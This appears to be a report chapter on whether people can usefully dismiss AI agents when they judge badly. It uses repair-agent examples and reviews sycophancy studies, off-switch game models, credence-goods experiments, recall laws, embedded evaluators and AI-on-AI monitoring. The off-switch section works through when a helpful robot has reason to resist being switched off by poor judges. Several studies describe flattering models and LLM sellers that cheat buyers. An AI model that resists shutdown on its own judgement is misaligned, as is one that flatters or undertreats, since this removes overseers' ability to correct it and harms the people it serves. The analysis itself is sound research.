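The power to dismiss an agent can give its supplier a reason to do the job properly even when the people who hold that power are ignorant and unfair. Suppose the supplier can save £10,000 a year by skipping the autumn boiler service, and would lose £50,000 in profit if the tenants dismissed the agent. The heating fails in 10 per cent of winters with the service and 40 per cent without it. The tenants know nothing about boilers, so they dismiss the agent whenever the heating fails, whatever the cause. Skipping the service raises the risk of dismissal by 30 percentage points, which costs the supplier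 £15,000 on average, more than the £10,000 it saves.

The threat weakens if tenants also dismiss agents for reasons that have nothing to do with repairs. Say there is a 50 per cent chance each year that they remove the agent in anger over a rent increase. The risk of dismissal is then 55 per cent with the service and 70 per cent without it. Skipping the service now costs the supplier only £7,500 on average and saves it £10,000, so the supplier does better to skip it. Achen and Bartels similarly think that blind retrospection in elections makes officials less diligent.

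Whether punishment is useful therefore depends largely on whether the person in charge can influence the event. No president can do much about sharks, so punishing a president for an attack deters nothing. Punishing a supplier for cold radiators can work, even when the weather is partly to blame. Tenants who accepted frost as an excuse would be fairer, but they would give the supplier less reason to prepare for it. Fowler and Hall cite research showing that more knowledgeable and rational voters are not always better off, and weaker incentives of this kind could be one reason.

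Deterrence fails when tenants never see the consequences of bad work, or see them only after the supplier has gone. It also fails when a fault costs more to correct than the supplier would lose. For example, the developer of the underlying model will not spend £2 million fixing it to save one association's contract.

### Keeping the choice open

People can have good reason to keep a right they could not use well today, because they may know more later. Suppose the tenants think their agent has a two-thirds chance of being good and a replacement would have a one-half chance. For now they should keep the agent they have. If they learn for certain during a hard winter whether it is good, they can replace it if it is bad. Their chance of having a good agent after the winter is therefore ⅔ + (⅓ × ½), or five sixths. If they had given up the right of recall at the start, it would still be two thirds.

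This argument assumes that the tenants are poor judges today but will wait until they know more before deciding whether to dismiss the agent. If they dismiss the agent on a rumour before the winter, they exchange a two-thirds chance for an even one. They must also get information they can understand before too much damage is done.

That last condition may become harder to meet. Mateescu warns that people who repeatedly delegate a task may lose the ability to supervise it, because they no longer practise the judgement it requires. Kulveit and colleagues think society's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. If they are right, a right of recall is most useful in the early years, when people still know how to do the work themselves, and saving it for later would be a mistake. The tenants could slow this decline by having a person handle a sample of the repairs each month.

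### Standing to demand reasons

A principal who can dismiss an agent can more easily insist on an explanation. Vandamme thinks voters need one before they can judge whether removal is justified. The board can ignore one tenant who asks why her block waited three weeks for a plumber, but ignoring her is harder if she and her neighbours are close to the 150 signatures needed to force a vote.

An explanation helps most when the tenants do not know what the agent did, because it can give them facts to check. It can also help tenants who have no technical knowledge. Pettit describes a committee whose members must defend their proposals with considerations that matter to everyone, so a member who can only say that a proposal benefits his own supporters invites ridicule. Similarly, if the agent put a block last for repairs because its residents complain less, the tenants can reject that reason without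 understanding plumbing. A technical explanation helps them less, because they may be no better at judging it than at judging the repair.

People can also demand reasons from the board without a right of recall. An ombudsman who could inspect the records and fine the board might get better answers than a petition would. Recall is most useful for this purpose where no such official exists.

### Facts that would decide between the two sides

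Housing associations could collect much of the missing evidence. Suppose 40 of them use repairs agents, and half, chosen at random, give their tenants a right of recall. Every year a surveyor inspects all the buildings, and the tenants rate their agent before seeing the surveyor's report.

| What to measure | Result that favours the sceptics | Result that favours the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents the tenants dismiss | Good and bad agents are equally likely to go | Agents with poor inspections go more often |
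| The state of the buildings | It is the same with and without the right | It is better where tenants have the right, even if they seldom use it |
| How closely tenants' ratings match the surveyor's | The match gets worse over the years | The match improves as tenants gain experience |
| What happens when tenants read the agent's explanations | They rate every agent more highly | Their ratings move closer to the surveyor's |

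The sceptics could be right about some of these and wrong about others. For example, tenants might dismiss agents almost at random and still get better repairs if suppliers overestimate how much the tenants notice. That would support the deterrence argument but not Pettit's, because the improvement would depend on the suppliers' mistake and could end when they discovered it.

The two Peruvian studies disagree about whether voters are more likely to keep a mayor who has done well, and AI agents have no comparable record yet. A survey could not settle whether people should have a say over an agent when their say improves nothing. Someone who thinks they should could still defend the right of recall even if every result favoured the sceptics, but not as a protection against bad agents.

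## How much dismissal gains when the principal judges badly

A right of recall protects tenants from bad agents only if the tenants dismiss bad agents more often than good ones. A simple calculation shows how much they gain or lose depending on whether they do.

### A formula for the gain from dismissal

Suppose an agent is good with probability *p* and otherwise bad. A good agent is worth 1 to the principal and a bad one is worth 0. After watching the agent, the principal dismisses it with probability *r* if it is bad and *f* if it is good. The replacement comes from the same pool, so it is also good with probability *p*, and changing agents reduces the principal's payoff by *c*.

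Dismissing a bad agent exchanges something worth 0 for something worth *p* on average, a gain of *p* − *c*. Dismissing a good one exchanges 1 for *p*, a loss of 1 − *p* + *c*. The overall chance that the principal dismisses a bad agent is (1 − *p*)*r*, and the chance of dismissing a good one is *pf*. Compared with never dismissing anyone, the principal therefore gains

(1 − *p*)*r*(*p* − *c*) − *pf*(1 − *p* + *c*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *f*) − *c*[*pf* + (1 − *p*)*r*].

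Imagine 100 housing associations, each with its own repairs agent. If *p* is 0.8, 80 of them start with a good agent and 20 with a bad one. The table shows what happens if changing agents costs nothing.

| How tenants judge | Bad agents dismissed, out of 20 | Good agents dismissed, out of 80 | Good agents afterwards | Gain per association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly well (*r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1) | 18 | 8 | 92.8 | 0.128 |
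| By tossing a coin (*r* = *f* = 0.5) | 10 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Misled by bad agents that please them (*r* = 0.2, *f* = 0.3) | 4 | 24 | 78.4 | −0.016 |

Even when tenants judge fairly well, 8 of the 26 agents they dismiss are good. They still gain, because most of the replacements are good too. Tenants who toss a coin gain nothing, and would lose if changing agents took any time or money.

Under the formula, even poor judges gain from dismissal if they are slightly more likely to dismiss a bad agent than a good one. Tenants who notice only one bad agent in ten, but never dismiss a good one, still gain 0.016. The gain also depends on how mixed the pool is. Tenants who judge fairly well gain 0.2 if half of all agents are good, but only 0.008 if 99 per cent are, because there are then hardly any bad agents to remove.

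If tenants judge again every year, the share of good agents settles where as many associations switch from a good agent to a bad one as from a bad one to a good one. The odds of having a good agent are then the odds in the pool multiplied by *r*/*f*. The pool's odds here are 4 to 1. Tenants who judge fairly well raise them to 36 to 1, so about 97 per cent end up with a good agent. For the misled tenants, the share falls to about 73 per cent.

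All this assumes that an agent's quality is fixed, that its supplier does not respond to the threat of dismissal, and that replacements are no better on average than the agents they replace. If suppliers improved their agents so that 90 per cent of new ones were good, even tenants who decided dismissals by coin toss would gain 0.05.

### When replacing agents blindly helps

A principal who cannot judge at all could replace the agent on a fixed date, whatever it has done. This gains nothing in the formula, because it removes good and bad agents at the same rate. But fixed-date replacement can help if the harm grows with an agent's time in the post.

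Suppose a bad repairs agent ignores a leak. The damage costs £1,000 if the neglect lasts one year, but £4,000 if it lasts two, because the damp spreads. An association that keeps one agent for both years has a 20 per cent chance of a bad one, so its expected damage is £800. If it changes agents after a year, without needing to know whether the first was bad, it expects just as many bad years, but they are less likely to be consecutive. There is a 4 per cent chance that both agents are bad and a 32 per cent chance that exactly one is, so the expected damage is (0.04 × £4,000) + (0.32 × £1,000) = £480, a saving of £320.

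If the fault lies in a model that both agents share, the saving disappears and the expected damage is £800 again.

Harm can also grow over the years as an agent collects door codes, passwords and standing arrangements with contractors, any of which somebody could abuse. Cancelling these permissions on a fixed date would remove much of the danger and let the tenants keep the agent. Replacing the agent would be a mistake if it works better the longer it has served the building.

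### Whether people prefer systems that flatter them

Tenants do worse than chance only if bad agents please them more than good ones. Flattery could have that effect. Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them when criticism would be more useful. Several experiments have tested whether people like such systems.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one language model. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement. They told two sycophantic versions to support the user, one gently and the other even at the expense of the facts. The default version had no such instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the default 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent.

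Almost 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or had it comment on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the default and the strongly sycophantic version did not differ significantly, although the two versions differed greatly in accuracy. If they had dismissed the version that satisfied them least, they would have dismissed the most accurate one.

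But the participants had little chance to notice what they were missing, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test and people who worked with the objective version did not write better emails. A user who loses money by following a sycophantic system's advice might rate it differently.

People also choose flattery when they can compare it with alternatives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AI systems about a personal situation. One system affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Most participants (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic system as the one they would most like to go on talking to. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging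 system more often said it gave the most objective advice. Choosing the sycophantic system is not necessarily a mistake, because being understood may be what someone wants from such a conversation.

In a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed personal matters with an AI system every other day for three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic system ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Yet they consistently found their conversations more helpful, and felt better understood as the weeks passed. They did not lose this preference with experience, perhaps because the harm appeared in their dealings with other people, where they had no reason to blame the software.

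*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports that people clearly prefer systems that validate them unconditionally. This preference gives developers a reason to build models that flatter people, especially when they demand a favourite model back, as users of OpenAI's GPT-4o did in 2025.

These experiments tested conversation, but a repairs agent also has to get repairs done. It can tell every tenant that her request is urgent, but a cold flat will stay cold until the heating is fixed. Flattery is most likely to mislead tenants about things they learn only from the agent's messages, such as why a repair has to wait.

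### Whether a helpful agent should let a poor judge stop it

In the dismissal formula, the agent accepts the principal's decision. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot designed to do what is best for a person would have reason to leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action but is not sure how much the action is worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

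Suppose the action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of doing harm, worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who knows the action's value and always decides correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the harmful one, so waiting is worth 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both outcomes. Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

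Now let the human make mistakes, stopping a harmful action with probability *r* and a good one with probability *f*. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − *f*) − 6(1 − *r*). The three kinds of judge from the housing associations give these results:

| The human | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges fairly well (*r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1) | 5.7 | 1 | Wait |
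| Tosses a coin (*r* = *f* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | Act |
| Is misled (*r* = 0.2, *f* = 0.3) | 0.1 | 1 | Act |

A robot that cares only about the human's good therefore has a reason to resist dismissal by the people who gain least from being able to dismiss it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Letting the toddler switch the car off would be irresponsible, even though something might be wrong with it.

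In "The Off-Switch Game", a robot gains *σ*²*s* − |*μ*|*k* by waiting for the human's decision if its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Here *s* measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and *k* is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting when it is less sure of the action's value. But if the human's decisions have no connection with that value, *s* is zero and waiting cannot help, however unsure the robot is.

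A designer could make the robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then choose worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot is hard to correct if it is overconfident and not much use if it is underconfident.

### When the agent knows something the principal does not

A human can also judge badly because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a perfectly rational human and an AI system that share the same goal but see different facts.

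In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI system has code that is equally likely to suit the old version (legacy code) or the new one (modern code), and only the AI system knows which. The table shows the value of running the code in each case. Not running it is worth 0.

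| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI system always waits for her decision. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. They get 0 half the time and an average of 2 the other half, which makes 1 overall.

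The principal and the AI system do better if the system runs legacy code at once and asks her only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the system asks, she knows the code must be modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 on average. The overall average is 7/4, and no other policy does as well. She makes no mistakes with the information she has, but always asking her leaves too many decisions to her because she cannot see the code.

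One remedy is to tell her which code it is. She can then refuse in both harmful cases, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved that if an AI system can communicate everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human without loss. This supports giving principals full access to an agent's records, although the model assumes the human can understand whatever she receives. Giving the human more information, but not all of it, can reduce how often the AI system should consult her. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI system does best by always asking if she knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, it should run one type of code without asking and consult her only about the other.

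Garber and colleagues also proved that an AI system that knows everything the human knows never needs to wait for her, because it can work out what she would decide and do it itself. For example, if it knew her version number as well as the code, it could reach the best average, 2, on its own.

This result depends on the person and the AI system having the same goal. Suppose the system's maker earns a fee worth 6 whenever any code runs, and has built the system to count that fee. Even the worst case is then worth −5 + 6 = 1 to the system, so it always runs the code, and the person gets (3 − 5 − 1 + 5)/4 = 0.5 on average. If she could veto the code knowing only her version number, she would get 1 on average, twice as much, even though the AI system has all her information and more.

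Garber and colleagues studied a single decision in which there is no penalty for asking the human. They add that a numerical goal may leave out part of what a person cares about. A repairs agent could know far more about boilers than the tenants do, but it would not know how much a noisy pump bothers a tenant unless she told it. It could reasonably ask her about the noise and choose the valve itself, provided the agent's supplier did not earn more from a particular valve.

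### How bad agents respond to better judges

An agent with goals of its own will adapt to how its principal judges it. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014) shows that voters can therefore end up worse off with more information, even if the information is free and they use it rationally.

In their model, a politician is a moderate with probability *p* and otherwise an extremist. Moderates always choose the policy voters want. Extremist incumbents want a policy at distance *θ* from that policy, and extremist challengers want one equally far away on the other side. The incumbent chooses a policy for the first term, voters decide whether to keep the incumbent, and the winner chooses a policy for the second term. Everyone gives the first term a weight of 1 − *δ* and the second a weight of *δ*.

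If voters see the policy itself, any departure from what they want exposes an extremist. The extremist must either imitate a moderate perfectly or give up on re-election and so have no reason to compromise. Imitating a moderate lowers the extremist's payoff by (1 − *δ*)*θ*² in the first term. Losing office lowers it by *δ*(4 − 3*p*)*θ*² on average in the second, because the successor may be an extremist from the other side. The extremist therefore refuses to compromise if *δ* is at most 1/(5 − 3*p*), which is about 0.38 when *p* is 0.8.

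If voters see only how well off they are, which depends partly on luck, a small compromise improves an extremist's chances a little. The extremist then goes part of the way towards the voters. With *p* = 0.8, *θ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.3, the model gives these results:

| | Voters see the policy | Voters see only how well off they are |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist's distance from what voters want, first term | 1 | 0.79 |
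| Chance that voters remove an extremist (*r*) | 100% | 62% |
| Chance that voters remove a moderate (*f*) | 0% | 38% |
| Voters' expected loss over both terms | 0.152 | 0.136 |

The informed voters lose more even though they never make a mistake. The dismissal formula would rate them as perfect judges, but it leaves out how the politician behaves before the vote. Information has a different drawback when politicians care more about re-election. Extremists then imitate moderates so well that informed voters cannot tell them apart, so these voters re-elect the extremists and get an extreme policy in the second term.

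Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that nobody can tell how well a democracy works from the competence of its voters alone. They do not recommend keeping voters ignorant, since information helps when the numbers are different.

The supplier of a repairs agent might face a similar choice if it earned commission from an overpriced contractor. If tenants saw every order, a supplier that cared little about renewing its contract might take as much commission as it could before they dismissed it. If they saw only the total bill, it might take less, hoping that they would blame the weather for the high cost. The remedy for tenants who see everything is to dismiss the supplier before its term ends, whereas the informed voters in the model have to wait for an election, after the extremist has served a full term.

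### Reputation and liability in markets for repairs

Economists call car repairs, medical treatment and similar services credence goods. The seller diagnoses the problem, and the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the service was the right one. A mechanic can do too little, do more than necessary, or charge for work he has not done. The tenants' repairs agent could cheat them in the same ways.

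*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment that set up such a market with 936 students. Each buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller could find out which. A thorough repair cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the minor one. Having the problem solved was worth 10 to the buyer. After each of 16 rounds, buyers learned whether their problem had been solved, but those who had paid for a thorough repair could not tell whether they had needed one.

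In some versions of the market, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, so sellers could build a reputation. In some, buyers could choose among four sellers. In others, a liability rule forced sellers to solve the problem. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| | Without liability | With liability |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers get an anonymous seller at random | 18% | 84% |
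| Buyers recognise sellers but cannot choose | 27% | 72% |
| Buyers choose among anonymous sellers | 13% | 92% |
| Buyers recognise sellers and choose among them | 14% | 96% |

Reputation lets buyers avoid a seller who has cheated them, so the bottom row comes closest to a right of dismissal. Without liability, reputation had almost no effect, and sellers still made the cheap repair for 64 per cent of serious problems.

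This happened partly because a seller who always made the cheap repair satisfied every buyer with a minor problem, which gave many buyers no reason to leave. Competition also left little profit in honesty. It pushed the average price of a thorough repair down to 6.33, so a seller earned 0.33 by doing the work and 4.33 by charging the same price but making the cheap repair.

Dismissal worked better when buyers knew what they had received. Dulleck and colleagues also tested a rule that sellers could charge only for the repair they had made. With this rule and no liability, the market achieved 16 per cent of the possible gain when buyers got an anonymous seller at random, and 46 per cent when they could recognise sellers and choose. Liability on its own achieved far more. Most sellers still overcharged under liability when they could, but overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller and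 does not waste it as a failed repair does.

The problem persists with language models. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran the same kind of market for a single round, with people, AI systems or both. Without liability, AI buyers and AI sellers completed no trades, and human buyers were less willing to deal with AI sellers than with human ones.

The most promising result in Erlei's experiments came when human sellers handed their decisions to an AI system and chose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, sellers who had told the system to maximise the combined gain of both sides took business from selfish ones, and the market became very efficient even without liability. The improvement vanished when the goal was hidden. Buyers could not assess the repair, but a visible goal gave them an instruction they could read and judge instead. For this to work outside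 a laboratory, somebody has to make sure the system follows the published instruction.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran 16-round markets in which GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, played every buyer and seller. Unless instructed to care about the buyer, sellers planned to make the cheap repair for nearly every serious problem. Buyers looked mainly at price and kept returning to sellers who cheated them.

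Reputation raised buyers' earnings with the default sellers but lowered them with sellers instructed to serve only themselves. In the second case, each group of four buyers earned $55, when it could have earned $102 by never trading. Erlei and Meub simulated only 15 markets for each combination of rules and instructions, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, the buyers were free to leave at any time and did not use that freedom to protect themselves, which should caution tenants who might let an AI system decide when to dismiss their agent. Telling the sellers to be fair had a much larger effect than reputation, cutting undertreatment to less than 5 per cent.

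The comparison favours liability partly because the experiment prevented sellers under that rule from choosing an insufficient repair. In real markets, as Erlei and Meub point out, it is often impossible to prove that an expert cheated or was negligent. Tenants can hold a supplier to a promise to restore the heating within a day, because they know whether their radiators are warm. If the supplier promises to replace pipes before they fail, tenants need someone who can inspect the pipes and whose findings the supplier has to accept.

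## Whether someone else can judge on the principal's behalf

Suppose the tenants hire a surveyor to inspect their pipes. They could hear her advice and then vote as they like, let her decide whether a complaint is serious enough for a vote, or let her dismiss the agent herself. The more she decides, the more it matters who chose her and who can remove her.

### Athens and Westminster

In the fourth century BC, Athenians voted ten times a year on whether their officials were doing their jobs well. A vote against an official suspended him, and a court then tried him. The jury either convicted him and set the penalty or acquitted him and returned him to his post. Voters could act on suspicion alone, because several hundred jurors would hear both sides before anyone lost his post for good. A lottery picked the jurors on the morning of the trial, and although nobody could remove them, they served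 only for that day.

The Athenians skipped the second stage in 406 BC. Their fleet had won a battle near the Arginusae islands, but there was a storm and the generals failed to rescue the crews of the wrecked ships. The Assembly removed the generals, then judged all eight itself in a single vote and executed the six who had come home. According to the historian Xenophon, the Athenians soon regretted this and turned against the men who had persuaded them.

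Under Britain's Recall of MPs Act 2015, a court or the House of Commons must find misconduct before constituents can sign a petition to remove their MP. Four of the first five petitions succeeded. Ian Paisley kept his seat in 2018 because only 9.4 per cent of his constituents signed, and the Act requires 10 per cent. Chris Davies lost his seat to a petition the next year, then stood in the by-election and lost.

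MPs vote on whether to suspend one another, though they do not choose the judges who try them. In 2021 the Committee on Standards, which has both MPs and lay members, found that Owen Paterson had lobbied for two companies that paid him. It recommended a 30-day suspension, which would have allowed his constituents to petition for his recall, but only if MPs approved it. The government persuaded a majority of MPs to postpone the decision and redesign the disciplinary system. It backed down the next day after a public outcry, and Paterson resigned before his constituents could sign a petition.

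The Act also gives constituents no remedy against an MP who is merely bad at the job. A similar rule would protect the tenants from a supplier that forges invoices, but not from an agent that honestly ranks repairs in the wrong order.

### A check before the vote

In Washington State, organisers of a recall must take their charges to a judge before they collect signatures. The judge decides only whether the charges, if true, would justify removal, and leaves voters to decide whether they are true. The courts let three charges go forward against Kshama Sawant, a Seattle councillor, and in December 2021 voters kept her by 310 votes. Washington's voters elect these judges but cannot recall them, even for blocking a popular recall.

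British courts establish what happened and constituents decide whether it matters, which is nearly the reverse. The British order suits the tenants better because they know how much a cold flat matters to them but may have no way to find out whether the agent hid a cheaper quote.

Vandamme's citizen jury would rule only on whether a recall vote is justified. A lottery would choose its members, so neither the government nor the organisers could pick them. If the jury sat for one complaint and then disbanded, as in Athens, nobody would need a way to remove it. The jurors would start out knowing no more than other citizens, but they would have time to hear evidence and a good reason to listen.

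The dismissal formula suggests what such a jury could achieve. The misled tenants dismiss 20 per cent of bad agents and 30 per cent of good ones. Suppose a jury allows a vote on 80 per cent of bad agents and 20 per cent of good ones, and the tenants then vote as before. As in the earlier examples, 80 per cent of agents are good and changing agents costs nothing.

| Who decides | Bad agents dismissed | Good agents dismissed | Gain per association |
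|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants alone | 20% | 30% | −0.016 |
| Jury, then tenants | 16% | 6% | 0.016 |
| Jury alone | 80% | 20% | 0.096 |

The jury turns a small loss into a small gain by stopping most mistaken dismissals. It cannot make tenants dismiss a bad agent they like, so most bad agents stay. Letting the jury decide alone would gain six times as much, but the other tenants would no longer have a say. A compromise would be to publish the jury's reasons before the vote, which might change some minds.

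### When the principal loses mental capacity

Under the traditional legal rule, an agent's authority ends when the principal loses mental capacity, because nobody is left to instruct or dismiss the agent. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had allowed his wife to buy goods on his credit and then became insane. The English Court of Appeal held that his insanity ended her authority, but that he still had to pay for what she bought afterwards because the shopkeeper had not known about his illness.

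Ending an agent's authority when the principal loses capacity protects people from unsupervised agents, but it also removes the agent when they most need one. If a woman asked her son to pay her bills and later developed dementia, his authority would end as soon as she could no longer pay them herself. In the 1950s, American states began to allow durable powers of attorney, which survive the loss of capacity. England followed in 1985. The current English version, the lasting power of attorney, requires an independent person to certify that the principal understands what she is signing, and a public office must register the document.

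The principal chooses the agent while she can still judge, and she can revoke the power of attorney for as long as she has the capacity to do so. After that, other people have to watch the agent. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model law for American states, lets her spouse, parents, descendants, carers, and government agencies that protect vulnerable adults ask a court to review what the agent has done. If the principal asks the court to drop the case, it must do so unless it finds that she is unable to revoke the power herself. In England, the Court of Protection can cancel the power if the agent acts against her best interests.

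Relatives can complain about the agent, but only the court can remove him. This separation is useful because relatives have their own interests. A daughter who expects to inherit may object that her brother spends too much on their mother's care, much as a defeated candidate may start a recall.

The tenants could likewise choose early, while the association still has a plumber and a retired heating engineer to advise it. The general meeting could appoint a surveyor, decide what she inspects each year, and let a national tenants' federation ask for an extra inspection. They could also keep a version of the old rule, under which the agent loses its power to pay contractors if nobody has inspected its work for a year. Its authority would then depend on somebody being able to judge it, even if the tenants no longer could.

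### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

A regulator can judge an AI system on behalf of everyone who uses it. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators "recall" AI systems, in the sense of recalling a faulty car rather than a mayor. Under Article 3, withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching more customers, while recalling it means getting it back from those who already have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. An order to stop selling the repairs agent to new landlords would be a withdrawal, and an order to switch it off for every landlord would be a recall.

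National authorities can order either measure when a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act's rules. Anyone, including a single tenant, can complain to them, but the authorities do not have to remove the system in response.

Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as the one the repairs agent runs on. The European Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may negotiate first and accept binding commitments instead. Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it is less clear what recalling a model would involve.

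The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems built into products.

The Commission's AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a panel of scientists can alert the Office to a danger. Developers can challenge the Commission in the EU's Court of Justice, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. A regulator this remote from the tenants might protect them from a model that helps criminals steal door codes, but it has little reason to notice that one block waits too long for a plumber.

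### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Regulators also depend on developers for much of what they know. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement because an evaluator who sees only the finished model can miss what happens while the developer trains it and uses it internally. For example, an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose much earlier in development.

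Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence, which includes owning no shares in the company, among an evaluator's requirements. Anthropic's first embedded team comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. For the pilots announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal. The table's sources are 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, for METR; Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, for Apollo Research; and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* for Transluce.

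| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team has, except for customer data, legal advice and, usually, the design of the models | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and some researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
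| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in set categories, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | How much access and information they really had | How redactions affect their conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected their conclusions |

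Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilots, since nobody forced the company to run them, but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

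METR has been willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. 春夏冬 reports that METR agreed in October, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. METR did not credit Anthropic's safeguards, and doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

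Outsiders have more trouble checking METR's reasoning. A second report from the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

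Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it, and that the two organisations are socially too close for a proper audit. He wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which give it no veto over METR's reports. But the lack of a veto matters less if Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but those examiners work for the state and a bank cannot dismiss them.

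Such a report would give the tenants only part of the information they need. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, also quoted in EconoTimes, points out that testing only a model may miss the effect of the software around it. METR might find the model safe even though the repairs agent built on it ignores requests because its supplier connected it badly to the association's email.

### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

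A person cannot read everything an AI agent does, but another AI system can. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one advanced model to review another's actions and written reasoning. The deployer usually appoints this judge and can replace it at will. The judge may block an action or only flag it for a person to review.

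Suppose the association has a second AI system check all 2,000 repair requests a year. The agent mishandles 20 of them. The monitor flags 90 per cent of the mishandled requests and 10 per cent of the others. That makes 18 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is correct. If the tenants treated every alarm as proof, they would soon dismiss a fairly good agent. But the plumber could check the 216 flagged jobs, about four a week, and find 18 of the 20 mishandled ones. The monitor is therefore useful for choosing which jobs a competent person should check.

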